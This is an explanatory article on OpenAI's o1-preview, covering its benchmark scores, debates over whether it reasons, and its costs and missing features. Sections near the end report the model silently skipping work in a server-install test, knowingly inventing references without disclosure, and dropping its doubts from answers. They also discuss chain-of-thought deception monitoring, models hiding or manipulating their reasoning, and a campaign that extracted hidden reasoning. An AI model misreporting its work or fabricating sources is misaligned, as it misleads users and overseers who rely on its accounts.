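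His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky went through a cipher from the research post. The prompt gave a coded message that decodes to "Think step by step" and asked the model to decode a second. In its chain of thought, o1-preview counted letters, considered anagrams, tried simple substitution and dropped each idea when it failed. It then found that each pair of coded letters stands for the letter halfway between them, so that o and y, the 15th and 25th letters, give t, the 20th. The second message was that there are three Rs in "strawberry". El-Kishky doubted that he could have solved the cipher himself. A cipher is ideal for this kind of search because only the right guess produces readable English.

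### Science questions

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and Diamond is its hardest part. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the same questions and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them. The research post omits the experts' score, which was just under 70% according to a *Nature* article that Human Progress reposted. OpenAI added that the result does not mean o1 is more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

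o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o varied widely by subject. With one answer per question, it led by 30 points in physics (89.4% against 59.5%), 20 in chemistry and 4 in biology (65.9% against 61.6%). Physics questions tend to need a chain of calculations, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. The scores therefore fit Brown's remark about the capital of Bhutan, that thinking longer does not help someone who lacks the information. In biology, o1 scored lower than o1-preview with voting, at 68.4% against 73.7%.

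### Programming contests

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and rates competitors much as chess players are rated. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that a competitor rated $R_A$ finishes ahead of one rated $R_B$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

On these ratings, o1-preview would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 93% of the time, and o1 ahead of o1-preview about 92% of the time. Compared with human competitors, GPT-4o was in the 11th percentile, o1-preview in the 62nd and o1 in the 89th.

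OpenAI simulated the contests and allowed ten submissions per problem. Its later paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), says that a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests. Human competitors see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest, so the models' conditions were similar but slightly easier. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

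For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained a version of o1 called o1-ioi. It had the same limits as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

That score depended on a good deal of engineering, which the 2025 paper sets out:

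1. The engineers split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Another passage of the paper says 10,000 for each problem.)
2. The model also wrote programs that generated 256 random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the rules of the task.
3. The system grouped together all programs that gave identical outputs on every input.
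4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then submitted programs from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not identify them. Identifying them matters in a contest, where nobody can submit 10,000 times, and in office work, where a user needs one correct spreadsheet.

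The 2025 paper showed how much a rating depends on how the model's programs are filtered and selected. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 by itself, 2,092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2,214 with the full selection procedure. The paper also showed that more reinforcement learning could replace most of this procedure. An early version of o3, o1's successor, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724 and scored 395.64 on the IOI problems within the limit of 50 submissions. For the IOI problems, OpenAI submitted the 50 of o3's 1,024 attempts that had used the most computation. Although nobody had designed o3 to do so, it often wrote a slow but reliable program in its chain of thought to check its fast one.

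Two details in the paper complicate the comparison. OpenAI still ranked 1,162 of o3's attempts at each problem before making ten submissions for the Codeforces rating. One problem counted as solved although only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were right. The paper also describes o1 as trained to write and run code while it works, which o1-preview was not, so some of the gap between their ratings may come from o1's ability to test its own programs.

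### Puzzles set by outsiders

Connections, a daily puzzle in *The New York Times*, gives the player 16 words to sort into four groups of four, with decoys that seem to fit more than one group. An independent tester ran 436 of these puzzles. GPT-4o had been the best single model with a score of 26.5, and the tester's own system, which combined answers over several rounds, had reached 37.8. o1-preview scored 87.1 on the same puzzles. The small o1-mini scored 42.2, perhaps because the puzzle needs broad knowledge of words and names as well as extended reasoning. The puzzle has no single procedure that a program could follow, but a solver can check an answer because one wrong group leaves words that fit nowhere.

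In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested how well o1-preview, a large reasoning model (LRM), could plan. They had been running new models through the same test, PlanBench, at Arizona State University since 2022 and had seen little progress. In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 moves. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and 35.5% for GPT-4o.

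They also tested a disguised version of the puzzle, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same logic but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. No earlier model had reached 5% on it, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. In case that version was in the training data, the team made a new one using random strings of letters. o1-preview still solved 37.3% of it, while previous models had solved none. A longer follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), reported the same pattern on a puzzle about moving packages between places, with scores of 94% in plain words and 52% in disguise.

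A model that only retrieved remembered solutions would have solved none of the problems written in random strings. A system that worked purely from the rules would have scored the same on both versions, as the conventional planning program Fast Downward did. It solved every problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the plain version and nearly two minutes on the random one.

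Each ARC Prize puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, which makes memorised methods less useful. ARC Prize tested o1-preview within a day of its release, and it solved 21.2% of the 400 public puzzles. GPT-4o solved 9%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, solved 21%. o1-preview took 70 hours, while the other two models took 30 minutes each.

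ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of puzzles. Anyone can read the public puzzles, and *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers did not want to send their fully private ones to companies that might train on them. On the semi-private set, o1-preview scored 18%, Claude 14% and GPT-4o 5%.

Terence Tao tried a prototype of o1 on research mathematics. He first gave it a vaguely worded question that could be answered by finding a suitable theorem in the literature. An earlier model had filled in the details with nonsense, but o1 identified Cramér's theorem and gave a satisfactory answer. On a hard problem in complex analysis, it reached a correct proof only after many hints, did not produce the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao then asked it to outline a formal proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The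 plan was sensible, but the code contained errors. Tao compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024), whereas earlier models had seemed closer to an incompetent one.

Three trials by one mathematician are not a benchmark, but they cover a difficulty of research that contests leave out, which is that nobody can say in advance which idea will work. A contest problem is guaranteed to have a solution within the contestants' reach, and usually only one answer counts.

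### Longer plans and impossible ones

PlanBench also shows that o1-preview did much worse on larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues made 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 moves. The wording was plain and the rules had not changed, but the model's score fell from 97.8% on the smaller problems to 23.6%, and most of the larger problems it solved needed fewer than 28 moves.

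A restriction on the preview may partly explain this. The number of reasoning tokens first grew with plan length, then levelled off, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports a limit of about 32,768 tokens on o1-preview's output, including reasoning. A higher limit might have improved the score, at a higher price.

A cap is less likely to explain the results on impossible problems. The team changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for the other 54. On a disguised version, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly classified 11.5% of the solvable ones as impossible. Earlier models almost never classified a problem as impossible, so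 even 27% was progress, but it was still a poor rate for a model that people might use to check whether a plan can work. Contest problems always have an answer, so a model trained on them may get little practice at identifying problems that have none.

### Familiar questions in unfamiliar form

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether o1-preview still bore marks of its first training, in which it learned to predict the next token. In an earlier paper, *Embers of Autoregression*, they had shown that language models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood should be irrelevant. (Autoregression is the technical name for producing text one token at a time from what came before.)

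One test of o1-preview used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but o1-preview was right 92% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 47% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely messages.

The researchers then compared common tasks with rare variants of them. People online often encode text by shifting letters 13 places but seldom 12, and they sort lists alphabetically far more often than in reverse. Earlier models did much worse on the rare variants, while o1-preview did about equally well on both. To check whether the tasks had been too easy, the researchers made some harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was clearly better at alphabetical sorting than at reverse sorting.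 It scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters, but the second kind took far more tokens and so cost more for customers who paid by the token.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for the same weakness in school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers in a template. They also wrote versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark added.

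| Version of the questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| One extra condition | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Two extra conditions | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| An irrelevant remark | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Changing names and numbers hardly affected o1-preview's performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the drops across all their models as a sign of pattern matching, but they concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions. Adding conditions also had little effect on o1-preview, although it hurt most other models' performance.

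The irrelevant remarks led both o1-mini and o1-preview to wrong answers. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A child might do the same, since school problems seldom include irrelevant details, so some of these errors come from guessing what the questioner intended. o1-preview's mistake on another question is harder to excuse. Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the task is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

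Adding an irrelevant remark lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with versions of the problems in which only the names and numbers were new. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that o1-preview and o1-mini share the limitations of the other models, but their results support a milder conclusion, since training on reasoning had roughly halved the problem. But real requests are full of irrelevant detail, and an email thread contains many more distractions than these word problems.

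### Reasoning or pattern matching

Researchers disagreed about what to call this mixture. Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. ARC Prize thought OpenAI had moved from a system that memorises answers to one that memorises ways of reasoning. Such a system would do well where a known method applies and struggle where a problem needs a new one. Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that any current model reasons in a formal sense.

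The argument reached a wider public in June 2025 with another Apple paper. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, in versions with and without long reasoning, and added o3-mini for final scores. It did not test o1, whose chain of thought OpenAI hides. The models had to solve four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

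On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning versions were ahead. Beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Just before that point the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. The results on easy puzzles matter most for o1 as a product. When a reasoning model found the right solution early, it often went on to explore wrong ones, so simple questions used more tokens than they needed.

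Most of the objections concerned the collapse. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that he credits largely to the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that the test included unsolvable cases. But these cases don't explain all the failures, because the Claude model tested had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

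Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped to avoid writing a tedious list of moves. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution would need some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. When he asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, nearly all succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that models will have seen many times, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning either way. He also conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit, since an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main cause of the failures.

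Random errors explain some of the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it completes an answer of $T$ tokens without an error with probability $p^T$. With one error per thousand tokens, it would finish the 5-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle almost never. So a small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse in a model that does not check its work. Lawsen quotes this formula but rejects the argument, because models can recognize their limits and change their approach. A constant error rate also leaves two of Apple's findings unexplained. The first is that Claude made about 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about four in the river-crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspected this was because large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The second is that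 models produced less reasoning as the problems got harder, which a constant error rate would not cause.

The evidence from o1-preview supports a position between the two camps. The model solved disguised puzzles that every earlier model had failed, which is hard to explain without some ability to work from stated rules. But that ability was much stronger on familiar material and on problems that took few steps. Whether to call it reasoning depends partly on the definition. In practice, users could not tell from a high score on one kind of problem how well o1-preview would do on a closely related kind.

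### Later models on the same tests

Some of these limits changed quickly. In December 2024, three months after o1-preview scored 18% on ARC's semi-private puzzles, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained that preview on the public training puzzles, and it released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize called the result a surprising step up and no longer said that only new ideas could close the gap. It later added a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles it described as demanding deeper abstraction.

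Progress was uneven across tests. The reasoning models that Apple tested in 2025 were newer than o1-preview but still failed on long puzzles. On ARC, where progress was fastest, the o3 preview needed 172 times as much computation to raise its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about five points for each tenfold increase.

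## Why o1-preview was hard to use in daily work

In September 2024, ChatGPT subscribers could give o1-preview a competition problem, but not a spreadsheet, a photograph or a web page to read. Missing features like these were one reason the model was hard to use in daily work. The others were its price, its delays and the quality of its answers. Some of these problems made others worse. For example, the model made up web links partly because it could not look up real ones, and users could not see the reasoning that led to the fake links.

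### Missing features

OpenAI admitted in its product post that o1-preview lacked most of these features. Scale, which ranks language models, noted that the code interpreter was also missing, and Willison noted that developers could not send requests in batches. The first four features in the table belong to ChatGPT and the other four to the API.

| Missing feature | What it does | Work affected by its absence |
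|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Fetches current pages for the model to read | Anything that happened after October 2023, when its training data ended |
| File upload | Gives the model a whole document or spreadsheet | Summarising a contract, comparing two reports |
| Image upload | Gives the model a picture | Reading a chart, a receipt or a screenshot |
| Code interpreter | Runs code that the model writes | Exact sums over a large table, drawing graphs |
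| Function calling | Lets the model request an action from other software | Looking up an order, booking a meeting |
| Streaming | Sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it | Chat applications, where people expect an immediate reply |
| System messages | Keep the developer's standing rules apart from the user's text | Customer-service assistants with a fixed role |
| Batch requests | Process jobs that can wait up to a day, at a lower price | Cheap overnight work on thousands of documents |

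Some of these gaps had workarounds. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, reported that o1 could fill out a request for proposal, the long standard form on which contractors bid for work. But as VentureBeat pointed out, a user would have to copy the form's text and paste it into the chat, which becomes tedious with many forms. Users could not upload photographs or charts.

For many developers, the lack of function calling was probably o1-preview's most serious limitation. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where a parcel is. With function calling, the model replies in a fixed format with the name of a lookup function and the order number. The shop's software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model writes the answer. Developers could imitate this by having o1-preview write its requests in ordinary text and extracting them with a program, as OpenAI did for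 some of its own tests. But developers who did this in a product had to handle any badly formed requests themselves.

At least one missing feature, image input, already existed in September but was not available to customers. OpenAI reported in its research post that the full o1, with vision switched on, scored 78.2% on MMMU, a test whose questions include images. But OpenAI (2024) also reported in the system card, a report on safety and abilities published with the models, that o1-preview and o1-mini had not been trained to use tools to run code or edit files, so adding a function-calling option would not by itself have made them good at using it. OpenAI restored several of the missing features with the full o1 in December.

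In its documentation, OpenAI recommended GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to developers who needed images, function calling or consistently fast replies. Microsoft gave similar advice in *OpenAI o1-preview*, a catalogue entry for cloud customers. Few developers could try the new models anyway. To reach the required usage tier, a customer had to spend $1,000 on the API and wait at least 30 days after the payment.

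### The price of a question

Developers paid by the token, and OpenAI billed o1-preview's reasoning tokens as output even though they never appeared in the reply. The cost of a question in dollars was therefore

$$\text{cost}=\frac{p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{visible}}+n_{\text{reasoning}})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens and each $n$ is a number of tokens. Take a question of 500 tokens, which is most of a page, and an answer of 300. Suppose that the two new models each write 5,000 reasoning tokens in between, while GPT-4o answers directly.

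| Model | Price per million tokens, in and out | Cost of the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $5 and $15 | 0.7 cents |
| o1-mini | $3 and $12 | 6.5 cents |
| o1-preview | $15 and $60 | 32.6 cents |

VentureBeat listed these prices the day after the release. They match ITPro's *OpenAI Strawberry*, which puts o1-preview at three times GPT-4o's price for input and four times for output.

Reasoning tokens account for 30 of the 33 cents that the question costs on o1-preview. That is why the question costs about 46 times as much as on GPT-4o, although o1-preview's price per token is only three to four times as high. The same question costs nine times as much on o1-mini as on GPT-4o, even though OpenAI charged less per token for o1-mini.

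The figure of 5,000 reasoning tokens is an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it. With 500 reasoning tokens, the question would cost about 6 cents. OpenAI suggested that developers allow around 25,000 for prompts that benefit from the models, and a question that used them all would cost $1.53. Developers could not know the bill in advance, because the number of reasoning tokens depended on how the model worked through the question.

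Thirty-three cents is a small price for an engineer who would otherwise spend an afternoon on a bug. But a company that answers 10,000 customer emails a day would pay $3,255 a day instead of $70, for replies that might be no better. A batch discount would have made o1-preview cheaper for work that can wait, which suits a slow model best, but OpenAI did not offer one. Michelle Pokrass, who led the technical side of the API, told VentureBeat that the company would adjust its prices in the following weeks and months.

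ChatGPT subscribers did not pay by the token, but the weekly message limits rationed the model for them in much the same way.

### The wait

OpenAI warned in its documentation that a request could take "anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes". ITPro, citing The Verge, reported an average of about 30 seconds per problem, and VentureBeat reported that some replies took over a minute. Neither figure comes from a controlled measurement, but both are consistent with the 40 seconds that Valmeekam and colleagues recorded for small block-stacking puzzles.

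The delay occurs because the model writes tokens one after another. In the worked example, it has to produce 5,000 of them before the first word of the answer. Streaming usually makes a slow model bearable because people can start reading before the reply is finished. Without it, someone using a developer's application would have seen no text until the whole reply was ready.

A 30-second wait is short for a proof but long for much office work, in which a person asks a chatbot for a draft, then asks it to shorten the second paragraph, change the tone and restore the old opening. Six such requests add up to three minutes of waiting, and the person could have made some of the changes by hand in that time. Anand Sukumaran, the technology chief of a small software company, found that GPT-4o was much faster than o1-preview at simple programs such as one that displays "Hello, World!".

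Fast Downward, the conventional planning program that beat o1-preview at block-stacking, was also orders of magnitude cheaper to run, according to Stroebl's *Reasoning Model Evaluations*. But few offices own such a program, and o1-preview had the advantage of accepting the problem in plain English.

### Too much thought and too much text

A reasoning model can also reason unnecessarily. Shojaee and colleagues saw this in other models on easy puzzles. Outsiders could not observe it directly in o1-preview because they could count its reasoning tokens but not read them.

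The best evidence about o1-preview itself is OpenAI's advice on retrieval-augmented generation, which many companies use to connect a language model to their own documents. A search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI told developers to include only the most relevant passages, "to prevent the model from overcomplicating its response". Willison called this a big change, because the usual advice was to include as many potentially relevant documents as possible.

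This is a difficulty for anyone who wants help with a long email thread or a folder of reports. Deciding what is relevant is often most of the work, and o1-preview did best when somebody had already done it. The advice is consistent with the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which adding one irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems lowered the model's score by 15 points. But the advice is only a line in a manual, and does not establish how often the problem arose or how much it affected the results.

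### Writing and other open-ended work

OpenAI's preference test of o1-preview against GPT-4o is the most direct evidence about quality outside puzzles. "Human trainers", who evaluate models' answers as part of their development, voted on responses to deliberately difficult prompts. This setup probably helped o1-preview, because extended reasoning can improve answers more on hard prompts, and the trainers compared finished answers, so a long wait would not have counted against it. Even so, they did not prefer it for some language tasks, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they favoured GPT-4o for personal writing.

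The system card's section on political manipulation includes a second comparison. OpenAI had people read pairs of short political messages, written as if for social media, and choose the more persuasive one. They chose o1-preview's message over GPT-4o's about 54% of the time, and o1-mini's over GPT-4o's about 47% of the time. Persuasiveness is only one quality of good writing, but o1-preview's lead here was small for a model that solved nearly five times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

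o1-preview still did well on some language tests. OpenAI had professional translators put the MMLU exam into 14 languages, and o1-preview beat GPT-4o in all of them. The gap was widest in Yoruba, where o1-preview scored 74% and GPT-4o scored 62%. o1-preview also led Scale's rankings for following precise instructions and for Spanish. Exams have right answers and precise instructions are fairly easy to check, so most of these results fit a model whose training rewarded checkable answers, though fluency in Spanish fits less well.

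Reports from the first day were more positive. VentureBeat collected examples of o1-preview planning staff schedules, assessing the risks of a merger, designing warehouses and writing white papers with citations. Some developers with early access reported improvements in drafting legal documents. These reports appeared less than 24 hours after the release, when hardly anybody could have carried out one of the plans or checked the citations. One founder, impressed by a marketing plan, wrote, "I can't believe the length of the answers." Length is easy to judge on the first day, and it may be part of what Altman meant when he wrote that o1 was more impressive on first use.

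Jason Wei, who helped build o1, wrote in a passage Willison quotes that strong scores on the AIME and GPQA did not always produce "something that a user can feel". Although he worked in science, he had trouble finding prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 succeeded and he could grade the answer. When he did find one, o1 felt "totally magical". He concluded that "we all need to find harder prompts".

That partly supports the idea that people were asking o1 the wrong things. But if one of the model's own developers had to search for questions that showed its advantage, such questions cannot have been common in everyday work. Looking for harder problems is reasonable advice for researchers, but it doesn't suit customers with routine tasks, such as finishing a newsletter. Willison expected to keep using mostly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. McLaughlin, an early enthusiast who thought o1-style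 models were the most exciting since GPT-4, wrote that they "suck on problems you should care about".

### Software beyond contests

Programming seems to be the kind of work where contest skill would help most. SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability on 500 real problems from GitHub projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen.

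OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to use file-editing tools, so it ran the model inside Agentless, a publicly available program that takes a model through each repair in fixed stages. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems. A nearly finished version of o1-preview solved 28.4%, and the released version solved 41.4%.

The final lead of eight points is real progress but far smaller than the lead on Codeforces, where o1-preview would finish ahead of GPT-4o in about 93% of contests. The eight-point lead is also somewhat uncertain. A research version of o1-preview without the extra safety training scored 38.4%, so results differed more between versions of one model than between o1-preview and GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o on all 500 problems but the other models on 477, because of technical issues.

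By contrast, in another test in the system card, OpenAI gave the models coding questions from its own job interviews, and the research version of o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 15 points. An interview question takes about an hour and contains everything the candidate needs. In a real project, the programmer has to find the relevant code, work out what the person who reported the fault meant, and fix it without breaking anything else. OpenAI cautioned that strong interview results do not necessarily carry over to longer work.

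### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks that take many steps. It had access to o1-preview for only six days, from 3 to 9 September. METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had tested, which the system card identifies as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A language model needs a scaffold to attempt such tasks. This is a program that carries out the model's requests, such as running a command, and sends back the results. With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. It seemed to struggle to use tools and to respond appropriately to unexpected results, but it seemed better than public models at writing a piece of code in one go, making a sensible plan and suggesting corrections. METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths, for instance by having o1-preview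 choose among several options at each step or advise other models. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the simple scaffold.

o1-preview was therefore better at planning a job than at carrying it out, which is also how OpenAI described its attempts at hacking exercises. The models often had good insights there but sometimes executed them poorly, or failed to change course when a first strategy did not work. A contest problem gives little practice in changing course on new evidence. Everything the solver needs is in the question, and no file turns out to be missing halfway through.

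METR thought that only a small proportion of these failures reflected fundamental limitations, and that a little further training or more computation would probably improve the results. It could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do. But anyone choosing a model in October 2024 still had to deal with the failures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed as well without a custom scaffold.

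In one of OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview had to install Mistral 7B, a freely available language model, on a server so that other programs could send it requests. It occasionally passed the automatic check, but people who read through the successful runs found that it had skipped major parts of the work without saying so, which would worry any employer. In several runs it had installed an easier model instead of the one specified. GPT-4o had behaved similarly, so long reasoning had neither caused nor fixed the problem.

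### Factual errors and invented sources

In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o1-preview made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and hallucinated (made something up) on 61%, while o1-preview answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 44%.

Judging by these numbers, o1-preview had not learned many more facts. GPT-4o's two figures add up to 99%, so it answered almost every question, rightly or wrongly. o1-preview's add up to 86%, so it apparently declined to answer about one question in seven. Most of the improvement came from guessing less. The same may be true of questions about people's birthdays, where the share of wrong guesses fell from 45% to 32%. When the models wrote freely, for example a short biography, o1-preview made 0.78 false statements per answer, barely fewer than GPT-4o's 0.82. The small o1-mini got only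 7% of the SimpleQA questions right.

But in another test o1-preview guessed more than GPT-4o. Some questions in BBQ, a test for social bias, do not contain enough information to answer, and the right choice is "unknown". GPT-4o got 97% of these right and o1-preview 63%. Where the text did contain the answer, o1-preview was far ahead, at 94% against 72%. It also guessed on impossible block-stacking problems, for which it usually wrote a plan anyway. In daily work, this tendency would be a problem when a request is vague and the right response is to ask what the sender meant.

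OpenAI's tests showed that both new models hallucinated less than the GPT-4o models, but its system card acknowledged anecdotal reports that they hallucinated more. The detail in o1-preview's answers may help explain these reports, since outside testers found that it made the model more convincing in some fields. Another explanation is that the new models couldn't browse the web. The tests compared what the models could recall, whereas ChatGPT subscribers could have GPT-4o search the web.

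In one example from the system card, a user asked for more references after a long conversation about brownie recipes. o1-preview wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses and so should write plausible ones. It then gave the user a dozen invented references, with links and summaries, and did not mention this limitation.

OpenAI found this case by instructing a copy of GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers and chains of thought. This monitor flagged 0.8% of them. In 0.38% of all the answers, the chain of thought contained evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. This happened mainly when users asked for articles, websites or books. The prompts were artificial and the monitor made mistakes, so the rate among real users could have been quite different. The cause is clearer. Without web access, the model could not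 fulfil these requests, and instead of saying so, it sometimes produced something that looked right.

An invented source is worse than a missing one in daily work, because someone has to check every link to find out which are real. Biologists who used o1-preview for a week in another OpenAI test had the same complaint about its citations, though all six found it sped up their searches.

### What users lost with the hidden chain of thought

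A user who could have read the brownie reasoning would have known not to trust the links. ChatGPT subscribers got a summary of the reasoning, but developers who used the API did not. In the example above, a developer pays 30 of the 33 cents for text that OpenAI does not let them see.

Hiding the model's reasoning mainly made errors harder to diagnose. A developer needs to know whether a wrong answer came from misread instructions, a misremembered fact or an arithmetic slip, because each needs a different fix. The bill was also hard to explain, since a count of 15,000 reasoning tokens does not show what the model used them for. Willison, who builds software on language models, wrote that for him "interpretability and transparency are everything", and that hiding key details of how a model had handled his prompt felt like a big step backwards.

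OpenAI conceded in 2024 that hiding the chain of thought from users had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. The system card describes a case where this failed. Someone asked for a word that fitted six obscure hints about game rulebooks. In its reasoning, o1-preview settled on "magic", noted that it could not be sure, and considered "battle" and "hope". Its answer presented "magic" as correct, justified it hint by hint, and left out the doubt, which was probably the most useful part of the chain of thought.

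OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It did not rank them, but it spent most of its explanation on monitoring. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that protecting the reasoning from supervision came first and that preventing distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs, was secondary. If customers could read the raw reasoning and complain about it, a company would be under more pressure to train the model to have presentable thoughts, which may teach it to hide its other thoughts.

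His ranking comes two years later, in an essay arguing for the importance of monitoring, but it matches the emphasis of the original post. Hiding the text is not strictly necessary for this purpose, since a company could publish the reasoning and refuse to train on people's complaints. Hiding it guards against the company's own temptation to train on them later, but it also kept customers from reading the reasoning.

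By 2026 the monitoring argument was harder to rely on. Pachocki still calls monitoring critical, but says OpenAI's ability to depend on it is "progressively diminishing". Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, some of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Concern about copying has since grown. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who, starting in early July, manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from that November, treats such copying as a safety problem, particularly in cybersecurity. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found smaller models learned more from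 exact reasoning than from summaries of it. If so, showing only a summary does protect the reasoning, and the text that o1-preview's customers paid for but could not read had some value to competitors. In 2024 OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding this text. It now presents the issue largely as a matter of public safety, though it presumably still has the commercial motive as well.

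O'Shei's objection is close to Willison's from two years earlier, that users pay for these tokens and need them to trace errors. But O'Shei is writing about agents, which act on their own for long stretches, and he thinks their chain of thought is often the first sign that something is going wrong. An o1-preview user who missed that sign might end up with a dead link to a brownie recipe, while an agent can do real damage before anyone notices.

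## The full o1 of December 2024: which weaknesses went away

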